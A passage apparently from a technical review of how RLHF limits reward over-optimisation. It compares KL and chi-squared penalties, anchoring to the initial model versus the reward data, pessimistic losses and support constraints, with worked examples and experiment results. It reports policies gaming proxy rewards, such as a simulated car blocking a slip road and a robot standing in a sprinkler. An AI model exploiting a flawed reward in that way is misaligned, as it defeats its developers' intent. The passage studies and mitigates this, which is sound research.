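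G* ≥ (1/ρ) · [ G − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ²(π ‖ b) ) ].

The proof splits the standardised learned reward into a part that follows the true reward and a residual:

z = ρ z* + u.

Under b, the residual u has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². Averaging both sides over π gives G = ρG* + E_π[u]. It remains to limit how far the policy can shift the residual's average. Since that average is zero under b,

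E_π[u] = Σ_y (π(y) − b(y)) · u(y) = Σ_y [ √b(y) · u(y) ] · [ (π(y) − b(y)) / √b(y) ].

By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most √(Σ b u²) · √(Σ (π − b)²/b). The first sum is 1 − ρ² and the second is χ²(π ‖ b), so G ≤ ρG* + √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. Splitting the true reward into ρ times the learned reward plus a residual instead gives G* ≥ ρG − √((1 − ρ²)χ²), which is also correct but guarantees an improvement for fewer policies.

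The theorem holds for any base, so it alone is no reason to prefer π_D to π_0. Both ρ and the distance to the policy differ between bases. The table applies the theorem to two extreme policies, one that always writes B (true reward 1) and one that always writes C (true reward 0).

| Base | ρ | Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward data, π_D | 0.92 | always B | 1.04 | at least +0.30 | +0.51 |
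| Reward data, π_D | 0.92 | always C | 99 | at least −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Initial model, π_0 | 0.36 | always B | 9 | at least −1.40 | +0.90 |
| Initial model, π_0 | 0.36 | always C | 9 | at least −0.11 | −0.10 |

A developer who picked the policy with the better guarantee would pick B if the base were the reward data, but C if it were the initial model, because both policies are equally far from π_0 and the reward model prefers C. Changing the divergence from KL to chi-squared does not fix this, because the anchor has to reflect that C is rare in the reward data.

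Multiplying out the constants in the theorem gives a training objective, which is to maximise the learned reward minus λ√χ²(π ‖ b), where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the learned reward's standard deviation. The better the learned reward agrees with the true reward on the base's behaviour, the weaker the penalty needs to be. In the example, λ is 0.38 standard deviations with π_D as the base and 0.93 with π_0.

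The same inequality also limits the rise in the learned reward itself to √χ² standard deviations. This closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in KL penalties, as long as the learned reward has a finite variance under the anchor. The heavy-tailed exploit in the previous section has a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100.

However, the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for real training runs. The chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, so a policy 10 nats from its base, a distance that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one of their tasks, has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. Even with ρ = 0.99, the learned reward would have to rise by 21 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy better than b exists but the theorem doesn't guarantee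 improvement for any policy. Maximising the bound still can't produce a policy worse than b in these cases, because staying at b gives a bound of exactly zero. But if weak models wrote the reward data, a guarantee of doing no worse than those models may be of little use to a developer.

### Policies that act over many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues state their theorem for agents that act repeatedly, and there the divergence has to compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions that it meets over time:

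μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t),

where γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. The RLHF penalty instead compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation, and small differences of that kind can accumulate. In one of their constructions, the base policy leaves a good situation with probability 1 − γ at each step, and another policy leaves it twice as often. With γ = 0.99, that is a change from 1% to 2%, or about 0.004 nats per visit, yet the second policy spends a third less time in the good situation. They prove that no penalty on the divergence between action distributions can rule out reward hacking in general.

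The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. The policy does not affect the prompt, so the occupancy measure differs between policies only through the response. The distinction would matter for a model that holds long conversations or uses tools, because its early actions change its later inputs.

### Experiments with one anchor and several divergences

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments, each with a proxy that a policy can exploit:

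- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward is a short commute. The unrestricted policy parks a car on a motorway slip road, which blocks everyone behind it and keeps the motorway fast.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some lockdown decisions.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
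- In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered.
- In the RLHF environment, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

They trained each policy with four kinds of penalty toward the same base, trying each kind at a range of strengths. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best strength, where higher is better. The occupancy columns use the version that covers both situations and actions.

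| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
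| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every kind of penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalties on occupancy did clearly better than penalties on actions in the glucose and tomato environments, and chi-squared did somewhat better than KL in most of the pairs. However, a version that covers only situations got the best result in the pandemic simulator with KL, at −10.24, and barely beat the base in the traffic simulator with chi-squared. Even the best pandemic policies scored far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. A developer without access to the true reward also could not choose the best penalty strength this way.

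In RLHF, the gap between the best chi-squared penalty and the best KL penalty is small compared with the gap between either and no penalty. But chi-squared was less sensitive to the choice of strength, beating the base policy at five of the nine strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, while KL did so at two. When they had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained policies with the base, the chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won 12% to 54%, because one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking.

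These experiments vary the divergence and hold the anchor fixed, so they are evidence about the form of the limit and do not compare π_D with π_0. Four of the five rewards are hand-written and have no training data. In the RLHF runs, the proxy was trained on an existing public preference dataset, but the anchor was the initial supervised model, not the source of that data.

### Pessimism when the data cover only some policies

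Reward data usually cover some good policies well and others hardly at all, which theorists call partial coverage. Their standard remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. This lowers a policy's score much more if it relies on rare responses than if it stays among well-covered ones, because the reward functions that fit the data give similar values to well-covered responses. With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, while optimising the fitted reward directly requires data that cover every policy the method might end up with.

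Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turn pessimism into a practical training loss, which they call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). It builds on direct preference optimisation, which starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = λ log( π(y) / π_0(y) ) + λ log Z.

Each policy π thus corresponds to a reward for which it is the best policy, and DPO chooses the policy whose reward best fits the comparisons. Liu and colleagues add the pessimistic requirement that the reward should give its best policy as little advantage as possible over a chosen baseline policy. With the KL penalty included, the best policy scores λ log Z. The baseline's average reward is the average of the formula above over the baseline's responses. Subtracting one from the other leaves

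−λ · E_baseline[ log( π(y) / π_0(y) ) ].

Minimizing this raises the probability that π gives to the baseline's responses, which is what supervised fine-tuning does. The full loss is the DPO loss plus a weighted supervised loss on the baseline's responses.

Their small example shows what the second part adds. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the initial model writes them with probabilities 45%, 45% and 10%. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, however the policy divides the probability between the other two. One minimum puts 50% on the first response and 50% on the third, which lowers the average true reward from 0.68 before training to 0.5. Also training the policy to imitate the preferred response rules out such minima and leaves a policy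 that always writes the first response.

RPO therefore has two anchors. The KL penalty inside DPO still refers to the initial model, while the supervised loss refers to the baseline, for which Liu and colleagues suggest either the preferred responses in the dataset or responses from the initial model. Their theory requires a baseline that the dataset covers well, which favours the preferred responses unless the initial model generated the data. Unlike the usual KL penalty, the supervised loss averages over the baseline's responses rather than the policy's, so it is largest when the policy stops producing responses that are common in the baseline.

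They guarantee that the shortfall in true reward relative to any chosen policy is at most proportional to C²/√N, where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how well the dataset covers the chosen policy. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they let the labelled responses come from somewhere other than the initial model, and their bound depends on the dataset's coverage. In experiments with two open chat models from the Zephyr series, RPO did better than DPO on the training distribution and on two standard chat benchmarks, and the probability of the preferred responses fell much less. Since RPO keeps DPO's anchor and adds a second, this result does not show how the reward data would perform as the only anchor.

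Huang and colleagues argue that a supervised loss is not enough. Existing proofs that it is enough require the set of available policies to be convex, meaning that if a network can represent two policies, it can also represent every mixture of them. A network of fixed size is not guaranteed to have this property. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, the combined loss can fail even when the data cover a good policy well.

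### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_0(y) with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to penalising the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The chi-squared part supplies the pessimism, and the KL part is mainly there to make the algebra work.

The change greatly reduces how far the policy can move. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty of strength λ allows the best policy to multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/λ). The combined penalty allows only about 1 + R/λ. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

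The trained policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy alone. The trained policy is therefore about as good as the best policy that the data cover well. However, the constant of proportionality contains e^(2R), which is about 400 for R = 3. Huang and colleagues regard this factor as unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry formula. The best penalty strength also depends on quantities that the developer does not know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

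### Low training error with a high cost

These limits are needed even when the reward model is accurate on its training distribution, as another example from Huang and colleagues shows. A developer has 1,000 comparisons of responses from a source that produces a safe response S half the time, a bad response W 49.9% of the time, and two rare responses, U and V, 0.05% of the time each. The true reward is 0.5 for S, 1 for U, and 0 for V and W. The developer knows all this except which of U and V has the reward of 1.

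In about 13.5% of such datasets, neither U nor V appears. Both candidate rewards then fit the comparisons equally well, and the training procedure may pick the wrong one, which scores V at 1 and U at 0. This wrong reward has the lowest possible training loss, and its average squared error over the source is only 0.001. A policy trained on it without a penalty always writes V and earns a true reward of 0. The source averages 0.25, and always writing S would earn 0.5.

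A KL penalty toward the source helps only within a narrow range of strengths. At the best strength, λ of about 0.145, the policy writes V 3% of the time and falls 0.030 short of S. Halving λ makes V as common as S, and the policy is then no better than the source. With the combined penalty of Huang and colleagues, the policy falls short by 0.003 at the best strength and by 0.005 at half of it. With 10 comparisons instead of 1,000, the shortfalls under the two penalties are proportionally much closer, at 0.16 and 0.13, so the advantage of chi-squared depends on having enough data for the reward model's remaining faults to be rare. A supervised loss on the source's responses would not help, because the source writes U and V equally often, so the loss is the same for both candidate rewards.

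In this example the initial model is also the source of the reward data, so the KL penalty fails even with the right anchor. A support constraint, such as the one in Dai and colleagues' Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, could exclude V only by treating it as too rare, which would exclude U as well. None of these methods can find U because the dataset contains no information about it, so the policy can do no better than S until someone labels new responses.

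## How far can the policy move under each anchor?

A KL penalty toward the initial model and one toward the behaviour policy can lead to very different results, even with the same learned reward and penalty strength. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives its highest score to D, the worst response.

| Response | Initial model, π_0 | Reward data, π_D | True reward | Learned reward |
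|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 28% | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1% | 40% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1% | 0% | −2 | 4 |

These numbers are only an illustration, and they favour the behaviour policy because the reward data contain many examples of the best response and none of the worst.

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the anchor by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With π_0 as the anchor and λ = 1, the products are

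0.70 × e^0 = 0.700, 0.28 × e^1 = 0.761, 0.01 × e^3 = 0.201, 0.01 × e^4 = 0.546.

The products sum to 2.208, so the policy writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 31.7%, 34.5%, 9.1% and 24.7%. Its average true reward is 0.345 + 3 × 0.091 − 2 × 0.247 = 0.12. With π_D as the anchor, the products are 0.300, 0.815, 8.034 and 0, and the average true reward is 0.089 + 3 × 0.878 = 2.72.

| Anchor | λ | A | B | C | D | KL from π_0 (nats) | Learned reward | True reward |
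|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained π_0 | – | 70% | 28% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| π_0 | 2 | 54.7% | 36.1% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| π_0 | 1 | 31.7% | 34.5% | 9.1% | 24.7% | 0.81 | 1.61 | 0.12 |
| π_0 | 0.5 | 1.9% | 5.7% | 11.0% | 81.4% | 3.69 | 3.64 | −1.24 |
| π_D | 1 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 87.8% | 0% | 3.73 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The last two policies are both about 3.7 nats from the initial model, but their true rewards are −1.24 and 2.72. Distance from the initial model therefore does not measure the risk of over-optimisation. That risk depends on whether the policy moved toward responses that the reward model can score accurately.

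The initial model produces C and D equally often, and D has the higher learned reward, so a policy anchored to the initial model produces D more often than C at every λ. No λ gives a true reward much above 0.35.

Part of the gap between the anchors arises because the reward data are better than the initial model's responses, with an average true reward of 1.50 against 0.29, and not because of errors in the reward model. Keeping the KL penalty toward π_0 at λ = 0.5 and forbidding only D removes this advantage and raises the true reward from −1.24 to 2.08. Anchoring to π_D allows the policy to move to C, but C is still difficult to find during training because the initial model writes it only once in 100 responses.

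### Density penalties and support constraints

Now suppose the reward data contain a little of D, at 30% A, 30% B, 35% C and 5% D, and the reward model still gives D a 4. With a KL penalty toward π_D and λ = 1, the policy now writes D 25% of the time, and the true reward falls from 2.72 to 1.51. A support constraint that permits everything in the data does much worse, with a true reward of −2, because the policy always writes D, which is now permitted and has the highest learned reward.

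The KL penalty is a density penalty, so it holds a response back more strongly the rarer that response is under the anchor. In this example, D starts out one-seventh as common as C and overtakes it only when λ falls below about 0.51. A support constraint treats all permitted responses alike, so if D is permitted, its rarity doesn't hold it back.

A stricter support constraint could allow only responses that make up at least 10% of the data. This would exclude D, so the policy would always write C and get a true reward of 3, which is higher than the KL penalty achieves at any strength. But it would also exclude a good response that made up 5% of the data. The developer has to choose the threshold without knowing which rare responses the reward model has misjudged.

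When the data contain no D, the two kinds of limit nearly agree. A KL penalty toward π_D gives D zero probability, and as λ shrinks the policy approaches always writing C, as it would under a support constraint. But a language model fitted to the data never assigns a response exactly zero probability. If it assigned D a probability of one in a million and C a probability of 40%, the policy would write D more often than C once λ fell below about 0.08.

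### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers first worked out these limits in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log. The agent estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action available next. Picking the next action with the highest estimate favours actions whose values the agent overestimates, and the log cannot correct the estimates for actions it doesn't contain. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) shows that these errors accumulate from step to step, and that a larger log of the same kind did not solve the problem in its test.

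If developers freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning, no feedback loop compounds its errors, but optimisation still pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Earlier methods kept the agent's whole distribution of actions close to the log's. Kumar and colleagues object that if the log came from a nearly random policy, the agent will also behave almost randomly, even when the log contains enough information to do well. Their alternative, BEAR, aims to forbid actions that the policy behind the log takes with probability below a threshold ε, and to leave the agent free to choose among the rest. Their bound on the agent's shortfall has two parts because a lower ε admits policies that the data cover badly, while a higher ε may rule out every good policy.

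The objection also applies to language models, though a smaller λ partly answers it. Suppose the reward data consist of 1,000 equally common responses, one of which is a point better than the rest. With a KL penalty toward π_D, the policy produces the best response only 0.3% of the time at λ = 1, but 96% of the time at λ = 0.1. Now add a response with a probability of one in a million, which the reward model wrongly scores a point above the best one. At λ = 0.1, the policy produces this bad response 22 times as often as the best one. At λ = 0.2, the bad response is rarer than the best one, but the best one appears only 13% of the time. No λ makes the best response likely while keeping the bad one rare. A threshold on probability under π_D does both if it is set anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand.

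BEAR did not have the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it compared samples from the two policies instead. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this approximation held the agent only loosely to the data. They fitted a model of the behaviour policy and used its probabilities directly. Enforcing a minimum probability in every situation was impractical, so they required only a minimum average log-probability, and turned this requirement into a penalty. For a language model, the resulting objective would be to maximise the average of

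r(y) + λ log π_D(y).

Jaques and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms, and this penalty omits the one that rewards variety, so the best policy always writes the same response. In the example with 5% D, it writes C when λ is above 0.51 and D when λ is below 0.51. The penalty therefore still favours common responses over rare ones, even though it began as a support constraint. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this preference by applying a fixed penalty outside the support and none inside. With the 10% threshold, the fixed penalty must exceed one point to keep the policy away from D.

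Wu and colleagues compared their method with five others on simulated robots, measuring how far each agent strayed into rare actions. At a given level of strictness, their method generally performed best. This result depended on a good model of the behaviour policy, and performance fell when they used a simpler one. They also chose λ by testing agents in the real environment, which in RLHF would mean measuring the true reward.

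Support constraints are not always the better choice. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call density penalties too restrictive in most cases, but the right limit depends on the dataset. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, therefore put the options on one scale. With a learned reward in place of their value estimate, the best policy is

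π(y) ∝ π_D(y)^w · e^(r(y)/λ),

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and w determines how much a response's frequency in the data counts. At w = 1 this is the KL solution. At w = 0 frequency does not count, except that responses absent from the data stay forbidden. As w grows, the policy increasingly imitates the most common responses.

In the example with 5% D and λ = 1, the true reward is −0.59 at w = 0, 0.49 at w = 0.5, 1.51 at w = 1 and 2.51 at w = 2. At w = 0, it reaches −2 only as λ shrinks to zero. A larger w helps here because the most common response is also the best one. Han and colleagues adjust w during training to keep the average log-probability of the agent's actions near a target, which the developer still has to choose. They report the best overall results on two sets of offline control tasks.

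### Responses with too few comparisons

A reward model also makes mistakes on responses like its training data. Dai and colleagues paired responses from policies in training with the initial model's responses, and checked how often a small reward model and the gold model preferred the same response. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the responses contained only tokens that the fitted behaviour policy supported, and on 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Avoiding unsupported responses thus removes many errors, but the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs.

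Some of these errors arise because annotators compared a response too few times. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the third response wins its single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If it does, the reward model fits the data best by scoring the third response infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained without a penalty always chooses it.

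The third option makes up one in 2,002 entries in the data, while the first makes up half. A KL penalty toward π_D with λ = 1 keeps the third option rarer than the first as long as the reward model overrates it by less than 6.9 points relative to the first. If the initial model chose all three options equally often, even a slightly higher learned reward would make the third more common than the first under a KL penalty toward π_0. A support constraint that permits everything in the data would give no protection. If training drove the third option's score to infinity, neither KL penalty would help.

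*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves a similar result for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. In its example, the initial model did not generate the data, which cover the best option well and a bad one poorly. However strong its penalty, DPO has at least about a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues also fails when its penalty is weak. Its guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that the initial model generated the data.

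A density penalty toward π_D suits this kind of error because rare responses tend to have the least reliable scores. But a response's share of the data is only a rough guide to how many comparisons it appears in. A response that makes up 1% of the data might appear twice in a small dataset and 20,000 times in a large one. The same penalty can therefore be too weak for the small dataset and too strict for the large one.

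Zhu and colleagues instead change how the reward model learns. After each pass through the data, they replace each label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's prediction. For pairs that appear often, the reward model learns the preference before the labels change much. For rare pairs, the labels drift toward 50% before it has learned much from them, so the score stays near its starting value. In their analysis, every gap between scores eventually shrinks to zero, so training has to stop before that happens.

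The experiments used reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6 billion. With ordinary reward models, the gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps of policy training, but with smoothed labels it kept rising. The KL penalty's anchor played no part in this comparison, so the result supports repairing the reward model but doesn't favor either anchor.

### Biases in the labels

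Collecting more comparisons does not remove an error that the labels share. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied one such error, a preference for long answers, in three datasets. WebGPT contains human-labeled answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers that users voted on, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
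|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length in the reward data (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Initial model's average length | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO, λ = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO, λ = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |

The labels favour long answers only slightly, but the reward models learned to favour them much more strongly. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and learned reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.72, and longer answers accounted for 98% of the rise in learned reward during training.

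Tripling the penalty toward the initial model made WebGPT answers much shorter but had little effect on length in the other two datasets. The more strongly penalised policies also did worse in comparisons judged by language models, winning only 43% to 45% of the time against the standard ones. These judges may be biased towards long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiments did not include a penalty toward the reward data, but the average answer lengths suggest how it could affect the policy. All three standard policies wrote longer answers than the average in their reward data, so this anchor might have restrained them. On WebGPT, however, answers in the reward data were already 69 tokens longer on average than the initial model's, so the anchor would have encouraged some of the increase. A support constraint would restrain length even less, since it would let the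 policy make every answer as long as the longest that the data support.

Both KL penalties limit how far the policy can follow the reward model's bias toward length, but they also limit useful changes, and neither corrects the bias itself. Correcting the reward model is more direct, though it doesn't always work. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons against the standard policy's. In RLCD, the same change barely reduced the reward model's correlation with length, from 0.67 to 0.62. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits a curve relating length to reward to correct for a nonlinear bias, and reports better results with both best-of-n sampling and DPO.

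### When the reward data are worse than the initial model

Anchoring to the reward data can do harm when weaker models wrote that data. Suppose the initial model writes A, B and C with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%, while the reward data are 70% A, 29% B and 1% C. The true rewards are still 0, 1 and 3, and D appears in neither distribution. The table gives the true reward under each limit, first when the reward model scores C correctly and then when a few unlucky comparisons make it score C at −1.

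| Limit | C scored 3 | C scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained initial model | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| KL to π_0, λ = 1 | 2.85 | 1.30 |
| KL to π_D, λ = 1 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Anything in the reward data, no penalty | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With a KL penalty toward π_D, training makes the policy worse than the initial model even when every score is correct, because the penalty pulls the policy toward the weaker model's outputs. A smaller λ or a support constraint avoids this. When the reward model underrates C, every limit in the table leaves the policy worse than before training, but the KL penalty toward π_0 preserves the most of what the initial model did well. A stronger penalty toward π_0 would preserve more, with the true reward falling only to 2.01 at λ = 10.

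Rashidinejad and Tian call this loss of good but poorly covered responses Type II reward hacking. They construct a case in which the initial model is already the best available policy, yet DPO has at least about a 10% chance of making it more than 0.1 points worse. The same is true of the combination of DPO and a supervised loss that Liu and colleagues use. Theories of pessimism do not address this failure, because they guarantee only that the learned policy will match the best policy that the data cover.

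Their remedy uses each source where it is more reliable, keeping the policy near the initial model where the data are thin and letting it follow the data elsewhere. It gradually moves the labels for rarely compared pairs toward the policy's current preferences, so that those pairs stop changing the policy much, while labels for common pairs keep their influence. Adding this step to their method raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 2 to 4 percentage points in each of four experiments with Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters. Two of the experiments used existing preference data and two used responses from the initial model.

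Reward data can also lack examples of some kinds of prompt. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model may be unable to judge any response to an unfamiliar prompt reliably. A model fitted to the reward data must also extrapolate to such a prompt, so a penalty toward π_D no longer keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. A penalty toward π_0 can't make the scores accurate either, but it can at least preserve the initial model's answer.

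## Does confining training to the reward data's region beat a KL penalty?

Confining training to the reward data's region beat a KL penalty when Dai and colleagues tried it. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), is a support constraint anchored to the behaviour policy, π_D. It kept raising the gold reward at distances from the initial model where a KL penalty toward that model no longer could. However, BSPO also differs from a KL penalty in how it limits the policy and which part of the training algorithm it changes, so the result doesn't show that π_D is the better anchor. In another group's 2026 tests on summarisation, BSPO beat a KL penalty with two small models but lost to it with two larger ones.

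### Estimating which tokens the reward data support

BSPO works on single tokens. Let s be a prompt together with the part of the response written so far, and let π_D(a|s) be the probability that token a comes next in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues call a token supported if this probability is above zero. A response with even one unsupported token counts as unsupported.

To estimate π_D, they use the two-output reward model described earlier, which they call ScoreLM. It keeps a language model's next-token layer beside the new scoring layer, and they train it to minimise the average of

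−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) − α · log π_D(y_t | x, y_<t).

The first term is the usual loss on comparisons. The second is the next-token prediction loss on the responses in the reward data, with its weight, α, set to 0.01. Over four repetitions at each of three model sizes, ScoreLM predicted preferences about as accurately as an ordinary reward model.

A fitted model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a token counts as unsupported when its estimated probability falls below one in 10,000. Because ScoreLM starts from a pretrained language model, a token that never follows s in the reward data can still count as supported if pretraining made it plausible.

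The rule tests each token separately, so it excludes strange words and abrupt changes of direction but can admit a long response that is unlike anything the annotators compared. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, is fully supported, even though its total probability under π_D is 10^(−400).

### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate Q(s, a), the learned reward that the policy can expect in total if it writes token a after s and then continues as usual. They improve the estimates with the Bellman operator, which replaces each one with the immediate reward plus the average value of the next token. BSPO changes this operator to

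Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′, b), if π_D(a|s) > 0,
Q(s, a) ← Q_min, otherwise.

Here s′ is s with a added, and γ discounts later rewards, as before. Q_min is r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward for one step, so no policy can do worse than Q_min.

A small example that ignores γ shows the effect. A response can begin with token L or M. M ends the response and earns a reward of 1. After L, the policy can write G, which earns 2, or U, which never follows L in the reward data. The reward model gives U a reward of 5, but U's true reward is −2. The initial policy always writes L, followed by G 70% of the time and U 30%.

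| Policy | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| BSPO after one update: always M | 1 | 1 |
| BSPO after two updates: L, then G | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary training: L, then U | 5 | −2 |

If Q_min is −15, the value of starting with L is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 15 = −3.1, so the first update switches the policy to M. The same update makes the policy prefer G to U after L. Starting with L is then worth 2, so the second update switches the policy back to L.

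Dai and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, repeated use of the operator converges to a single set of values. Each supported token's value lies between Q_min and its ordinary value. To see why it can't be below Q_min, let m be the lowest value of any supported token, and let p be the probability that the token written after it is supported too. Then

m ≥ r_min + γ · [ p · m + (1 − p) · Q_min ].

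Since r_min = (1 − γ) · Q_min, this rearranges to (1 − γp) · m ≥ (1 − γp) · Q_min, so m is at least Q_min. Therefore, no supported token ranks below an unsupported one, so apart from ties, a policy that always chooses the highest-valued token chooses a supported one.

Once a policy writes only supported tokens, BSPO gives those tokens their ordinary values, whereas a reward penalty also changes the value of responses that the reward model can judge well. Dai and colleagues prove that once the policy writes only supported tokens, each update improves it until it is the best such policy. The first update can still lower the learned reward, as in the example, because the initial policy may get some of its reward from unsupported tokens.

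The theorem is about the learned reward, so it implies a better true reward only if the reward model ranks supported responses correctly. In the previous section's example with 5% D in the reward data, the theorem guarantees that the policy ends up always writing D, the worst response.

### From the theory to a training run

For language models, Dai and colleagues build the rule into PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value V(s) of a partial response. One round of training goes as follows:

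1. The policy writes a batch of responses. ScoreLM scores each response and estimates π_D for each of its tokens.
2. The algorithm subtracts a KL penalty toward the initial model from the reward.
3. It computes an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the response turned out than the critic had predicted.
4. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative ones less probable, within its usual limit on the size of an update.
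5. The critic learns to predict −15 after any unsupported token, and the usual value after any other.

The KL penalty in the second step is surprising in a method meant to replace it. Dai and colleagues say that they kept this part of standard RLHF in the published algorithm because it is compatible with BSPO, and that their main comparison with a KL penalty is fair. But they don't include the penalty's strength in their list of settings for BSPO, so it is unclear whether their BSPO policies had one anchor or two.

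The rule reaches the policy only through the advantages, and this makes it weaker than the figure of −15 suggests. In the published algorithm, the advantage of token t is

δ_t + γκ · δ_(t+1) + (γκ)² · δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

and κ is a setting between 0 and 1. The value just after token t, V(s_(t+1)), appears in the first term with weight γ and in the second with weight −γκ, for a total of γ(1 − κ). Suppose the critic would normally predict 2 and the rule changes this to −15. With γ = 1 and κ = 0.95, the unsupported token's advantage falls by 0.85, not by 17. With κ = 1 the change has no direct effect on it at all. Meanwhile, the next token's advantage rises by 17, because the policy appears to have recovered from a very bad position. The list of settings doesn't include κ, so the strength of the rule in the experiments is hard to judge.

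### The gold-reward experiments

Dai and colleagues trained a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many different models. The gold model then relabelled 30,000 comparisons, on which they trained ScoreLM reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model. They compared BSPO with five alternatives:

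- PPO without a KL penalty.
- PPO with a KL penalty toward the initial model on each token.
- Constrained PPO, which aims to hold the learned reward at the level where earlier runs had begun to over-optimise.
- An ensemble of four reward models, with a deduction from their average score when they disagree.
- The same kind of ensemble, using the lowest of the four scores.

With all three reward models, BSPO's gold reward rose along with its learned reward and ended higher than any alternative's. Most of the alternatives over-optimised. Constrained PPO held the learned reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing, so a given learned reward did not reliably mark where over-optimisation begins. Dai and colleagues think the ensembles failed because all four models overrated the same unfamiliar responses.

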